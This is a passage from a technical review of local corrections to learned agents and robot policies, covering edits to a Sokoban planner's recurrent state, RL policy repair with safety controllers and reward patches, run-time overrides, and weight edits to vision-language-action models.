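2. Plan extension kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, pass a high value on to the next square. Some extend the plan forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
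3. At a wall or another obstacle, the network produces a negative value. The same kernels carry it back along the route and cancel the squares that led to the obstacle, which lets another branch take over.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The network trained on small boards, and on a 40-by-40 board its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. In a close parallel to the multiplier in the linear example, multiplying the weights that maintain and update the state by 1.2 let the plan reach further, and the agent solved the level. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

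The researchers found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. All of these networks had the same design and played the same game, so an agent built on a language model may plan quite differently.

### What one changed square does to the plan

Suppose an engineer gives one square on the planned route a negative value, as if a wall stood there. The kernels should carry that value back along the route to the last junction, where the plan can switch to another branch. Changing one number would then redirect every move after the junction.

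The opposite edit should make the agent plan through a wall. When Taufeeque's team forced the negative values at a wall to be positive on one level, the planned route ran straight through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels and measured how often the neighboring square on the route kept its value. The rate was 85.1% in long-term channels, which represent moves more than about ten steps away, and 48.9% in short-term channels, probably because negative values in short-term channels also help the network choose between directions.

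Editing the recurrent state at a single square can also improve a plan. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent always pushed the nearest box onto the nearest target, blocking a corridor it needed later. Editing one square to represent the agent walking into the corridor, or pushing the box aside, allowed the agent to solve levels of this kind. Here too, they repeated the edits, stopping once the box had moved.

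If the engineer makes a square negative only once, the next observation still shows open floor there, and the neighboring squares start to restore the old route. If the other branch at the junction is almost as good, it can win before the old route recovers and then suppress it. If it is much worse, the old route should return. In terms of the linear example, the multiplier is above 1 when the routes are nearly tied and below 1 when one is clearly better.

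A real wall appears in every observation, so it acts more like a repeated edit. Bush and colleagues show five examples in which a new wall blocked the planned route, and the agent found another route in all five. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched in only three of five examples. They suspect that it treats some plans as finished and stops searching. If the delivery robot works similarly, getting it to change its route may be harder when a locked door is opened than when an open door is locked.

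### One-shot and repeated edits

Repeating an edit at every step tests whether the edited part of the state controls behavior. A one-shot edit tests whether the agent carries the change forward without further edits. The second test matters more for a local edit, since correcting the state at every step amounts to running a second controller alongside the agent.

In the linear example, adding 1 at every step brings the total effect to $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the multiplier. This is 2 when $a$ is 0.5 and 10 when $a$ is 0.9. The effect looks permanent while the engineer keeps making the edit, but when $a$ is 0.5, it falls from 2 to about 0.002 ten steps after the engineer stops.

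Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in Sokoban. When they stopped steering the agent toward a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. When two plans were equally good, they could make the agent commit to either one. This fits the prediction from the competition between branches, although the paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

The researchers suggest that their edits sometimes failed because they changed only the square that the box or agent was on, while the state still contained contradictory information about other squares. (Written plans have the same problem when someone corrects one line and leaves the conclusions drawn from it.)

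A one-shot edit can last when it sets most of a route rather than one square. In a case study from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. The researchers edited only the starting state, filling in all but the last two squares of each route. The agent then chose the longer route and dropped the shorter one. When they left three squares of the longer route unfilled, the agent chose the shorter one. The network seems to settle on whichever route it completes first with a strong enough signal, and it normally finds short routes because they take fewer steps to fill in. The case study covered only one level.

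Repeated edits can also become too strong. Bush and colleagues found that success fell when they scaled the vectors up too far, probably because the state no longer resembled anything from training. The 2024 paper uses an edit that adds only what is missing:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

Here $h$ is the state at one square, $p$ is the probe's vector for the target direction, $h \cdot p$ is the probe's current reading and $\alpha$ is the target reading. If the reading is already at least $\alpha$, the edit adds nothing, so repeating it doesn't keep increasing the change. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

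The Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so each observation can counteract an edit. The two-disc model received no observations after the patch. The delivery robot falls between the two because it receives observations but can't see the east door until it gets close. A one-shot edit may therefore last long enough to affect the turn. If it fades too soon in tests, the engineer could repeat it until the robot has turned toward the west stairwell. Bush and colleagues stopped adding the direction vector at a similar point, but they kept suppressing the short route until the end of the episode, so the engineer would still need to check that the robot doesn't turn back.

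## Repairing a reinforcement-learning policy at the states where it fails

An engineer has to repeat an edit to the recurrent state on every round, but a change to the policy lasts. In policy repair, the engineer teaches the delivery robot different actions in the states where it consistently fails.

Repair has four steps, with a choice to make at each:

1. Find the failing states. The usual way is to run the policy and record where it fails, although the mistake may have come many steps earlier. For small networks, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, instead calculate every input that leads to an unsafe output. This is exhaustive, but it covers one output at a time, so it could miss an endless loop in which every single action is allowed.
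2. Obtain better actions. These can come from a person, a safety controller, a separately trained skill or the policy's own second choices.
3. Change the policy in those states. If the policy is a table, the engineer overwrites some entries. If it is a neural network, the engineer trains it on the new actions, which can affect other states too.
4. Protect the rest. The engineer can penalize departures from the old actions, mix in examples of the old behavior, or reject any change that breaks a run that used to succeed.

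### Copying a safety controller

A safety controller is a second, more cautious program that checks each action before the agent takes it. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, the controller uses a model of how the system moves to search for a sequence of later actions that would keep the system safe for a set number of steps after the proposed action. If it finds one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the controller substitutes its own.

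Naive repair uses these interventions as training data. The engineer runs the policy and the controller together, records every state with the action the system took, and fine-tunes the policy on all the records so far. The engineer repeats these steps until the controller no longer intervenes.

The repaired policy can be safe and still perform worse than the original. The controller accepts any safe action, however slow or clumsy, and a policy that copies it perfectly inherits those actions. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a run lasts $H$ steps, and $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities that the controller intervenes at least once, twice and three times in a run. The paper shows that the interventions add at most

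$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \epsilon_3 \frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

to the expected cost, and concludes that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon. But the first term is enough by itself. A run without interventions is the same as before, and a run with interventions can cost at most $H$ more. If the controller steps in during 10% of 100-step runs, the extra cost is therefore at most 10.

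Imperfect copying can also change the policy's behavior in states where the controller did not need to intervene. In one experiment, a simulated car that had learned to drive around a roundabout at 8 meters per second skidded out of its lane when researchers added an icy patch. Naive repair taught the car to return to the lane, but when the researchers removed the ice, it still steered inward at that spot and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary.

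### Staying close to the original policy

The same paper's remedy is minimally deviating repair, which in essence solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_{\theta_0}(s_t) \big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with every } s_t \text{ safe},$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the original policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the repaired one and $s_t$ are the states that the repaired policy visits. This is hard to solve directly because the engineer can change only the weights, while the safety condition applies to the states those weights lead to. The method therefore improves whole runs first and then trains the policy on them:

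1. Start with a naively repaired policy and record some of its safe runs.
2. Adjust the states and actions of each run together, so that the actions move closer to what the original policy would do. The model of the system's motion excludes impossible runs, and the safety condition excludes dangerous ones.
3. Train the policy on the adjusted runs. If the controller still intervenes, apply naive repair again.
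4. Repeat until the deviation stops falling.

On Mountain Car, the researchers added a speed limit at the top of the hill, which the original policy broke. That policy took 83.8 steps on average. Naive repair produced a safe policy that took 89.3 steps, and minimally deviating repair produced one that took 84.9. The results on the icy roundabout were similar:

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane center (m) |
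|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

With the ice gone, the car with the minimally deviating repair stayed in its lane.

This objective suits corrections that leave most of the route unchanged, but it works less well when a locked door requires a different route. Once the delivery robot has turned toward the west stairwell, the original policy would turn it around again, so the objective counts each further step west as a deviation, even though the repair is meant to produce those steps.

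### Protecting the starting points that already work

A policy often has to succeed from many starting points with one set of weights. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital robot that reaches a patient in time from everywhere except the kitchen. Training it on runs from the kitchen can make it fail from the living room, because the same weights control both routes. There may be no set of weights that works from every starting point.

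The method repairs as many starting points as it can without losing any that are known to work. It first divides the possible starts into small regions and runs a verifier on each. If a region passes, the policy provably succeeds from every point in it. The policy may still succeed throughout a region that doesn't pass, because the verifier is conservative. The method also runs the policy from 100 sample starts in every region and computes a robustness score $\rho$ for each run. The score is positive if the run succeeds and grows with the margin of success.

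The repair uses simulated annealing, a form of random search:

1. Pick the failing region with the highest average score, since it is probably the easiest to repair.
2. Add a little random noise to all the weights.
3. Score the new weights by

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} \rho(s) + \frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G} \log \rho(s),$$

where $F$ contains the failing sample starts and $G$ the protected ones. The logarithm drops steeply as a protected run gets close to failing.

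4. Keep the new weights if the score improves. Sometimes keep slightly worse ones too, less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck. But reject any weights with which a protected sample fails.
5. Add the repaired regions to the protected ones and move on to the next failing region. At the end, run the verifier again.

The rule in step 4 compares the outcomes of whole runs, so it allows every action to change as long as the run still succeeds. This makes it a closed-loop form of protection, unlike a locality score.

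Lu and colleagues tested the method on an underwater vehicle that has to keep within a set distance of a pipe and on Mountain Car. They compared it with the same search without the protection:

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Failing regions before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Repaired, with protection | 730 | 123 |
| Repaired, without protection | 730 | 189 |
| Proven regions that lost their proof, with protection | 0 of 141 | 0 of 366 |
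| Proven regions that lost their proof, without protection | 9 of 141 | 29 of 366 |

On the underwater vehicle, protection did not reduce the number of repairs, but its benefit was also small. After the unprotected search, the number of failing regions equaled the number left unrepaired, so no sampled run failed in the nine regions that lost their proof. On Mountain Car, protection reduced the number of repairs by about a third.

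The method also protects only what the verifier has proved. Before the Mountain Car repair, 11 regions had neither a proof nor an observed failure. Judging from the totals, 10 of these contained failures after the protected repair. A delivery robot's policy would have far more such regions, because verification is slow. Verifying one Mountain Car region took more than half an hour on average, for a network with two layers of 16 neurons.

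### Overwriting a table and retraining a network

If the policy is a table, a repair can change only the faulty entries. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) used such a policy to let people without training in reinforcement learning fix a bot that plays a copy of *Super Mario Bros.* The user pauses the game where the bot goes wrong, picks the features that matter (such as an enemy close behind), and suggests an action and a subgoal, such as killing the enemy.

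The system then builds a small practice environment that fits the description, where only reaching the subgoal earns a reward. The bot starts each attempt with the suggested action, then mostly follows its old policy, taking more random actions after each failure. After three successes, the system computes a new policy from this experience and copies it into every state that matches the description. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

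Of 13 users, 12 got the bot through a level designed to make it fail in three places, and 8 made every change they wanted. Fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers changed the rewards and retrained eight bots from scratch. Retraining took 3 to 7 hours per bot, and none of the eight overcame all three faults.

These patches can still change the agent's action in states where the old one was right if the user's description leaves out a feature that matters. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that two patches with conflicting goals can cause unwanted behavior when their descriptions cover similar states.

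A single training update to a neural network can change the agent's actions in many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this for DQN, an agent that estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states.

This would lower a locality score to about 90%, but performance may suffer much less. If the agent values "left" at 1.00 and "right" at 0.99, a tiny shift in either value can reverse its choice. By the performance difference lemma, that reversal lowers the return only slightly unless the agent makes it very often. The agents were also still learning, whereas a finished policy may have larger gaps between its action values. A repair can also use smaller steps, so 10% isn't a forecast for a repair.

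Many training methods limit how far one update can move a policy, but the limit may not hold in every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) points out that under PPO, a widely used method, the policy's change can stay within the limit in the states of the current training batch and silently exceed it in others, including states updated earlier. If an engineer trains the robot on a batch of failures at the east door, limiting the changes in that batch doesn't guarantee that its behavior at the west door will change as little. The paper also describes how changes build on each other in agents with separate value and policy networks, because each network trains on the other's output.

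### Repairs from the states the policy reaches

The most detailed recent evidence comes from drones. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AeroRSI*, repaired a policy with 2 billion parameters that flies a simulated drone to a target from a written description. They ran three rounds of repair, each with the following steps:

1. The current policy flies 7,611 training routes. The researchers mark the states 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions before each failure and draw 2,400 of these at random.
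2. The simulator restores each state and tries several actions there: the original one, up to four others sampled from the policy, and three from simple rules, such as climbing.
3. After each candidate action, the policy flies on by itself for up to 20 actions. This gives a rough estimate of the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$.
4. The researchers keep a candidate if the drone then avoids failure and makes progress, and does so again on a second attempt. The original action has to fail again or do clearly worse.
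5. They train the policy on the accepted actions.

After three rounds, the success rate on 3,005 test routes rose from 46.4% to 67.5%, and the share of flights that ended in a collision fell from 38.6% to 19.1%.

Step 3 accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers trained the policy on the actions of a standard obstacle-avoidance rule, without checking whether the policy could continue the flight after them, success fell by 6.6 points. This resembles naive repair, where the training data also come from a controller that the policy may not be able to follow. Training on random picks from the three rules without the check raised success by 2.8 points, compared with 15.2 points for the same rules with the check.

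Wu and colleagues also found that a policy trained only on repairs drifts in states that need none. Turns made up about 30% of the repairs, and after one round of training on repairs alone, the drone turned in 19.6% of its actions, compared with 15.8% when the training included their remedy. That remedy, behavior retention, mixes in states from successful flights and trains the policy to keep doing there what it already does:

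$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{repairs}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retained}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\hat a \mid o)\big].$$

Here $o$ is what the drone observes, $a^*$ is the accepted repair, $\hat a$ is the action the policy preferred just before this round, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Using the latest policy's actions matters because the original demonstrations could pull the drone back toward behavior that earlier rounds corrected.

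Without retention, 32.0% of flights ended in a collision, versus 29.5% with it. But the success rates were almost identical, at 57.5% and 57.6%, so in this test retention affected the type of failure more than the failure rate. The loss also doesn't penalize the original action, because an action that is wrong just before a palm tree may be right in many other places. When the researchers trained the policy only to prefer the repair over the original action, success fell to 0.1%.

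The first round's repairs remained useful, with 87% to 89% of them still meeting the acceptance test when later policies flew on from them. But new failures appeared elsewhere. On routes where both the original policy and its first repaired version failed, their failure points were typically 40 meters apart, compared with 13 meters when one policy flew the same route twice. Training again on the first round's repairs therefore gave a success rate of only 60.3%, while a second round with newly collected failures gave 66.0%. An engineer who repairs the robot's turn toward the east stairwell should run the whole round again, because the robot can now reach places where nobody has seen it fail.

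The reported statistics imply that the three rounds fixed about 900 test routes and broke about 270. The broken routes are weak evidence of damage, because flying the same policy twice changes the outcome on about a quarter of the routes. But flights also changed more broadly. The typical flight's highest point rose from 10 to 36 meters, because many repairs climb over obstacles, and the share of flights that ran out of time grew from 1.2% to 6.8%.

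On a real robot, researchers can't restore the state before a failure. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead make the repair while the task is still running. When a learned detector predicts that the robot arm is about to fail, a vision-language model chooses a short skill, such as picking up a cube. The skill takes over from the arm's current position, and then the policy resumes. The researchers train the policy on the successful skill segments and the original demonstrations, leaving out the mistakes that led to the repairs.

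They compared this with adding the same amount of new human demonstrations of the complete task:

| Task | More demonstrations | Repairs by skills |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes (success) | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Putting tape in a drawer (success) | 50% | 60% |
| Preparing coffee (average progress) | 46% | 71% |
| Sweeping blocks (average progress) | 63% | 84% |

With 20 to 30 test runs per task, the first two differences amount to one or two runs, and each method had only one training run per task. But the larger gaps on coffee and sweeping suggest that the source of the corrections matters. This fits the imitation-learning bound of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, which depends on errors in the states the trained policy visits. Those states may be missing from the demonstrations. For example, a demonstration that starts with a tidy table may never show what to do after the cup slips.

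### Patching the reward

An engineer can also change a policy indirectly, by editing the reward and training the policy again. Malomgré and Simoens do this with reward patches. The engineer only has to judge that some states should receive less reward, and does not need to know the right action.

Policies trained with the patched reward had a higher average return than those trained with the unpatched one on four of five standard simulated robots. The largest gain was for the four-legged Ant, from 3,974 to 4,816, although results varied a lot between the five training runs.

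The patches can also add rules that the original training data didn't contain. In a test with eight simulated walking robots in shared corridors, patches against crowding reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. In an earlier test with four robots, a patch that began at a distance of 0.35 corridor widths had almost no effect, because a robot covered about that distance before its next decision. Starting it at 0.50 removed about two-thirds of the collisions. A reward patch at the east door would similarly have to start far enough away for the robot to respond in time.

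A local reward patch is weak when the task rewards the agent for breaking the rule. In another version of Ant, the robot earned a reward for forward progress even when it moved too fast or tilted too far. Patches raised its return from 2.89 to 5.22 but lowered the rate of violations only from 88.4% to 80.2%. A penalty based on checking the rule at every step lowered violations to 1.9%, but the return fell to 0.20 because the robot barely moved. A more gradual penalty improved on both of those figures, with 1.6% violations and a return of 1.72. None of these methods prevents a forbidden action, because they only change the reward.

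### Overriding an action at run time

An override prevents the failure without changing the policy's weights. The safety controller on the roundabout, for example, replaces the car's action whenever it predicts trouble. The protection starts immediately, but the underlying mistake remains and, as Lu and colleagues note, comes back if someone uses the network without the override.

Overrides can also be slow and disruptive. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, but the controller took 0.39 seconds on average to compute one. Switching between the policy and the controller made the driving less smooth, and the car's speed dropped as low as 1.2 meters per second.

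The policy may also perform badly in the states an override leads to. To find out how much their drone relied on climbing, Wu and colleagues capped its altitude at 15 meters above the start by cutting any command that would take it higher. On 999 test routes, the original policy's success fell from 50.2% to 36.4%, and the repaired policy's fell from 66.4% to 49.7%. Neither had trained with the cap. Some routes may be impossible under it, so the policies' failure to adapt may not explain the whole drop.

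Suppose an override stops the delivery robot from pushing the east door and makes it step back instead. If the policy doesn't change, the robot walks up to the door again, and the override sends it back again. What would break this loop depends on how the agent learns and plans:

- If the agent trains on the actions it actually carried out, it learns to copy the override, as in naive repair. It may then step back from the door without being told to, but this alone doesn't teach it to take the west stairwell.
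- If it trains on the actions it proposed and their results, the override becomes part of its environment. It can learn that trying to push the east door wastes time and choose another route from the start. But it may also come to rely on the override and propose dangerous actions because they never have consequences.
- If it plans with a world model, the model has to predict what the override will do. Otherwise replanning produces the same route.

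## Editing the weights of a robot policy

Repairing a policy by training requires examples of better actions. Some policies already take the better action when given a clearer wording of the instruction. In that case, an engineer can calculate a change to the weights that makes the policy respond to the original wording as it does to the clearer one, without any training.

### A cube dropped on the way to the bowl

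Abbas and Seraj tried this in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* on $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model with about 3.35 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm. Its vision-language part processes two camera images, the robot's state and the instruction. A second network, the action expert, uses the results to plan the next 15 movements, and an output head turns the plan into commands for the joints and the gripper. The model had not been trained on any of the test tasks.

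The robot succeeded in 9 of 64 episodes when told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". It nearly always reached for the cube first, but typically lifted it a few centimeters and let go before reaching the bowl. When it did put the cube in the bowl first, it finished the task about seven times in nine, so it seemed to have the necessary skills.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed 21 recorded decisions in which the robot let go too early, keeping the images, robot state and random noise the same and changing only the wording of the instruction. When they renamed the cube, the model still let go too early in all 21 cases. Putting "in the bowl" next to the cube, as in "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", reduced the early releases to between one and three. The model had apparently applied "in the bowl" only to the banana. In full episodes, the clearer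 wording raised the number of successes from 3 to 22 out of 32.

An engineer who controls the instruction could use the clearer wording and skip the weight edit, which is for cases where the original wording has to stay.

### Copying the clearer wording into the weights

The edit uses six of the recorded early releases. Abbas and Seraj built it as follows:

1. Run the model on each decision with both wordings. Compare the two runs at 72 positions that they share: 32 for regions of the camera images and 40 for the robot's state and the fixed parts of the prompt.
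2. At each layer $\ell$ of the vision-language part, record the numbers that enter the output matrix $W_\ell$ under the original wording, averaged over the six decisions. Each position gives one key, and the 72 keys form the rows of $K_\ell$.
3. Record how the layer's contribution at each position differs under the clearer wording. These differences form the rows of $V_\ell$.
4. Add to $W_\ell$ the change

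$$\Delta W_\ell = K_\ell^\top \big(K_\ell K_\ell^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} V_\ell, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-3}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_\ell K_\ell^\top)}{72}.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here equals the sum of the keys' squared lengths. $\lambda$ is therefore a thousandth of the keys' average squared length. It keeps the change small but makes the match slightly inexact, so $K_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell \approx V_\ell$. The calculation covers 17 of the 18 layers.

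As with ROME's edits to facts, the correction also affects other inputs, depending on how much they resemble the keys, but this formula lacks the matrix $C$, which reduces the effect on common keys. The researchers also built a version with 160 keys from five other tasks, each with a required change of zero. It fixed the problem about as well as the first version, but they had found no real side effect of the first version for it to remove.

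On the recorded decisions, the edit removed all 21 early releases. It also left 9 correct carries and 19 decisions about the banana unchanged.

### Results on new starts

The researchers then froze the edit and ran both policies from 128 starts that they had not used to develop it. The original policy succeeded in 27 episodes and the edited policy in 106. The edit fixed 81 episodes that had failed and broke 2 that had succeeded. In 75 of the 81 fixed episodes, the unedited robot had dropped the cube on the way. The edited robot dropped it in 15 of the 81 but recovered each time, so part of the gain came from recovering after a drop.

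A random edit to the same layers, with the same rank and size, did not help. On 64 of the same starts, the policy succeeded 9 times with the random edit and 50 times with the real one, compared with 13 and 9 times in two runs without an edit. The unedited policy succeeded 57 times when given the clearer wording, so the real edit produced most of the gain from rewording.

A smaller variant used only the image positions in nine layers. It takes 5.3 million numbers to store, or 0.16% of the parameter count, and it raised success from 19 to 102 of 128 starts. On a further 64 starts, however, it succeeded 41 times, compared with 55 for the full edit. The 0.16% describes only the compressed form. Once applied, the small variant changes 7.4% of the model's stored values and the full edit changes 13.4%. The edit is local in that it targets one misreading, though it slightly changes hundreds of millions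 of weights.

The researchers also ran the full edit unchanged on 15 other tasks. Success at picking up eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64 attempts, and success at putting a cube to the left of the bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. Success at putting the cube to the right stayed at 0 of 32. None of the other tasks changed significantly, but the tests had only 16 or 32 starts each and could have missed a moderate drop in success.

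Interpreting "in the bowl" correctly does not explain either improvement. Abbas and Seraj suspect that the edit strengthens a general signal that the object in the gripper is the one to carry. If so, these gains are leakage that happens to help, and the same signal could do harm in a task where the robot should put an object down quickly.

### Where the edit goes

The researchers wrote the effect of the clearer wording into other parts of the model too, using the same six decisions. They also tested an output-head edit that a language model had built independently, which included a gate, a condition that switches the correction on only in certain states. The last two columns come from the same 64 new starts:

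| Place of the edit | Early releases left (of 21 recorded) | Gripper closes in first planned movements | Successes (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 2% | 5 |
| Vision-language part | 0 | 2% | 55 |
| Action expert | 1 | 52% | 20 |
| Both of these | 0 | 2% | 43 |
| Output head | 2 | 94% | 0 |
| Output head, with a gate | 0 | 9% | 30 |

The plain output-head edit removed 19 of the 21 recorded errors, but the edited policy failed every episode. It closed the gripper before the arm had reached anything, so it couldn't pick up a cube.

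The plain edit could not distinguish between two situations that need opposite actions. It pushed the gripper toward closing by 1.09 (in the model's internal units) when the robot was about to drop the cube, and by 1.10 when it was approaching the banana with an open gripper. The gated edit pushed by 1.46 in the first situation and 0.15 in the second. Its gate used examples of decisions that should stay the same, which the plain edit lacked.

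Seven of the recorded decisions were approaches to the banana, and the plain edit closed the gripper in six of them, which was a warning sign. But none of the recorded decisions came from the start of an episode, when the robot approaches the cube, so they couldn't show that the edit would spoil the first movement. An engineer who counted only the removed errors would have seen a 90% success rate.

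Editing the action expert had a similar but milder problem. This network scales down the output of the edited matrices, so the required change was about as large as the weights themselves. In the vision-language part, it was 1.7% of their size. Adding the action expert edit to the vision-language edit brought the planned movements closest to those under the clearer wording, but lowered success from 55 to 43.

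The two wordings first lead to different results in the vision-language part, so a small change there lets the action expert compute the right plan by itself. The edit carried over to the other two tasks only when it was made there. Earlier studies cited in *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) found that edits to multimodal models work far better on the language side than on the vision side. In $\pi_{0.5}$, though, the most important positions inside the vision-language part were those for the images. Changing only those positions removed all 21 early releases, while changing only the prompt and state positions left 13. The researchers hypothesize that the model encodes its interpretation of the instruction in its representation of the scene, which the action expert then uses.

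### A corrected decision that changed nothing

An edit can fix the decision it targets and still be nearly useless, as happened when a robot had to stack three cubes. In the failed episodes, the robot stacked two cubes, then hovered above them with an empty gripper and either closed it on air or pulled the top cube off again. A language model wrote an edit that turned one unit of the action expert into a detector for this situation and kept the gripper open.

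Over 32 episodes, the number of decisions that closed the gripper on air fell from 73 to 5, while successes went from 16 to 17. On 64 new starts, successes went from 35 to 39. Of these episodes, 17 changed from failure to success and 13 from success to failure, a difference well within chance.

The robot still had trouble placing the third cube. Without the edit, it reached that cube in 24 of the 32 episodes and finished 16. With the edit, it reached the cube in 27 and finished 17. The count of 73 errors was therefore a poor predictor of how much the edit could help, probably because a stuck robot repeats the same error many times in one episode.

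The performance difference lemma leads to the same conclusion. If the old policy drops the third cube anyway, both actions lead to failure, so the advantage of keeping the gripper open is zero, however often the edit corrects the decision. *AeroRSI* avoided this problem in its drone repairs by accepting a new action only if the policy could continue successfully after it.

### When to edit and when to train

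Abbas and Seraj propose a rule: edit when some input already makes the network do the right thing, and train when none does. Their other failures fit it reasonably well:

- The robot never picked up a flat box that was too long for the gripper at its usual angle. The best of ten edits got the wrist to a suitable angle in all 16 episodes, up from 9, but the robot still never succeeded.
- A mustard bottle had to go into the left bin. One edit sent the robot to the correct side in 30 of 32 carries, but the bottle kept slipping, and success only went from 8 to 11 of 64.
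- The robot often reached for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face instead of a yellow block. No rewording changed where the arm went, and each of three edits scored 21 of 64, compared with 28 without an edit.

The researchers drew the rule from these cases, so the cases can't test it independently. Seven blind trials are better evidence. Each gave a fresh copy of the language model Claude Opus one failing task and no information about the distilled edit. Only the copy given the cube and banana task produced an edit that passed. It found a working instruction first, and its edit raised success from 11 to 27 of 64. Another copy, whose task was to put the cube to the left of the bowl, found no edit worth submitting, even though the edit distilled from the banana task had more than quadrupled success there. The useful input may therefore belong to a different task, so failing to find one doesn't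 show that no edit would work.

Support for the first half of the rule comes from Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* They tested another version of $\pi_{0.5}$, which could turn on a stove but picked up a plate when asked to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". A language model changed the vectors that represent individual words, moving each toward a word the robot handled correctly:

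$$E'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,E_i + \alpha_i\,\bar E_i.$$

$E_i$ is the old vector, $\bar E_i$ is the vector of the familiar word (or the average of several), and $\alpha_i$ sets how far the old vector moves toward $\bar E_i$. Changing 65 vectors raised success on 765 reworded instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%. Of these instructions, 48 went from failure to success and 4 went from success to failure. As expected, no outcome changed on the 430 instructions that contained none of the edited words, because the model doesn't use the changed vectors on them. An edited word can still cause problems in a task where it has a different meaning.

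In 13 further sessions on other problems, such as new camera angles and recovery from errors, the language model withdrew 12 edits, and the one it kept gave no significant gain. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesize that edits can remove an obstacle but not create an ability, since there may be a better edit that the model didn't find.

The second half of the rule is on weaker ground. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, wrote corrective movements straight into the action expert without looking for a wording that worked. They looked for situations in which a robot with two arms repeatedly got stuck, such as hovering above a bell without pressing it. A language model then rewired two units that were almost never active, one for each arm, so that they would recognize the stuck state and add a movement, such as lowering the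 gripper. Each edit changed about 6,000 parameters. Three of the five worked on new scenes:

| Task | Scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Reversing the direction of the bell edit lowered success from 91 to 64 of 100, and reversing the basket edit lowered it from 70 to 34 of 100, so the added movements themselves mattered.

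Even if other scenes count as inputs, the rule doesn't separate the successful edits from the failed ones. These robots already succeeded in most other scenes, but the rule would then also cover the two tasks on which the edits failed. The robot put a can into a pot in 38% of scenes and pressed a switch in roughly half, and neither edit gave a significant improvement. The successful edits all had a recognizable stuck state and a simple movement from which the policy could carry on. This also explains the stacking result, where the state was recognizable but the policy couldn't finish afterward. The results also qualify the finding about placement, since the action expert can be a good place for an edit if a gate confines the edit to the right states.

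Abbas and Seraj cite two more reports of large gains. Guo and Xie raised success on one task from 28 to 82 out of 92 by changing four parameters, and Gupta and colleagues raised the success rate at folding from 51% to 75%. Training had probably supplied the skill in both cases, because Guo and Xie edited policies already trained on each task, and Gupta and colleagues built their change from the difference between two trained models.

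Very small networks can be given new skills without training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch, and these outplayed networks trained for 100 million steps. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes networks written in the same way that steer a real tractor. Larger models still need training to gain skills they lack. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reports that Astra raised a language model's mathematics score from 7.9% to 48.1% by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly, but could not meaningfully improve a model that rarely had this problem. Patching a network can also be harder than writing one from scratch. In *WeightBench* (2026), language models produced working control policies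 from blank networks but lacked the precision to patch existing ones safely.

### Editing the actions instead of the weights

An engineer can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and train a second network, an editor, to adjust the policy's actions. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an editor on 112 simulated tasks. The editor receives the camera images, the robot's state, the instruction and the policy's next five planned actions, and outputs a corrected version of those actions. The researchers then tested it on 18 tasks that only the policy had trained on.

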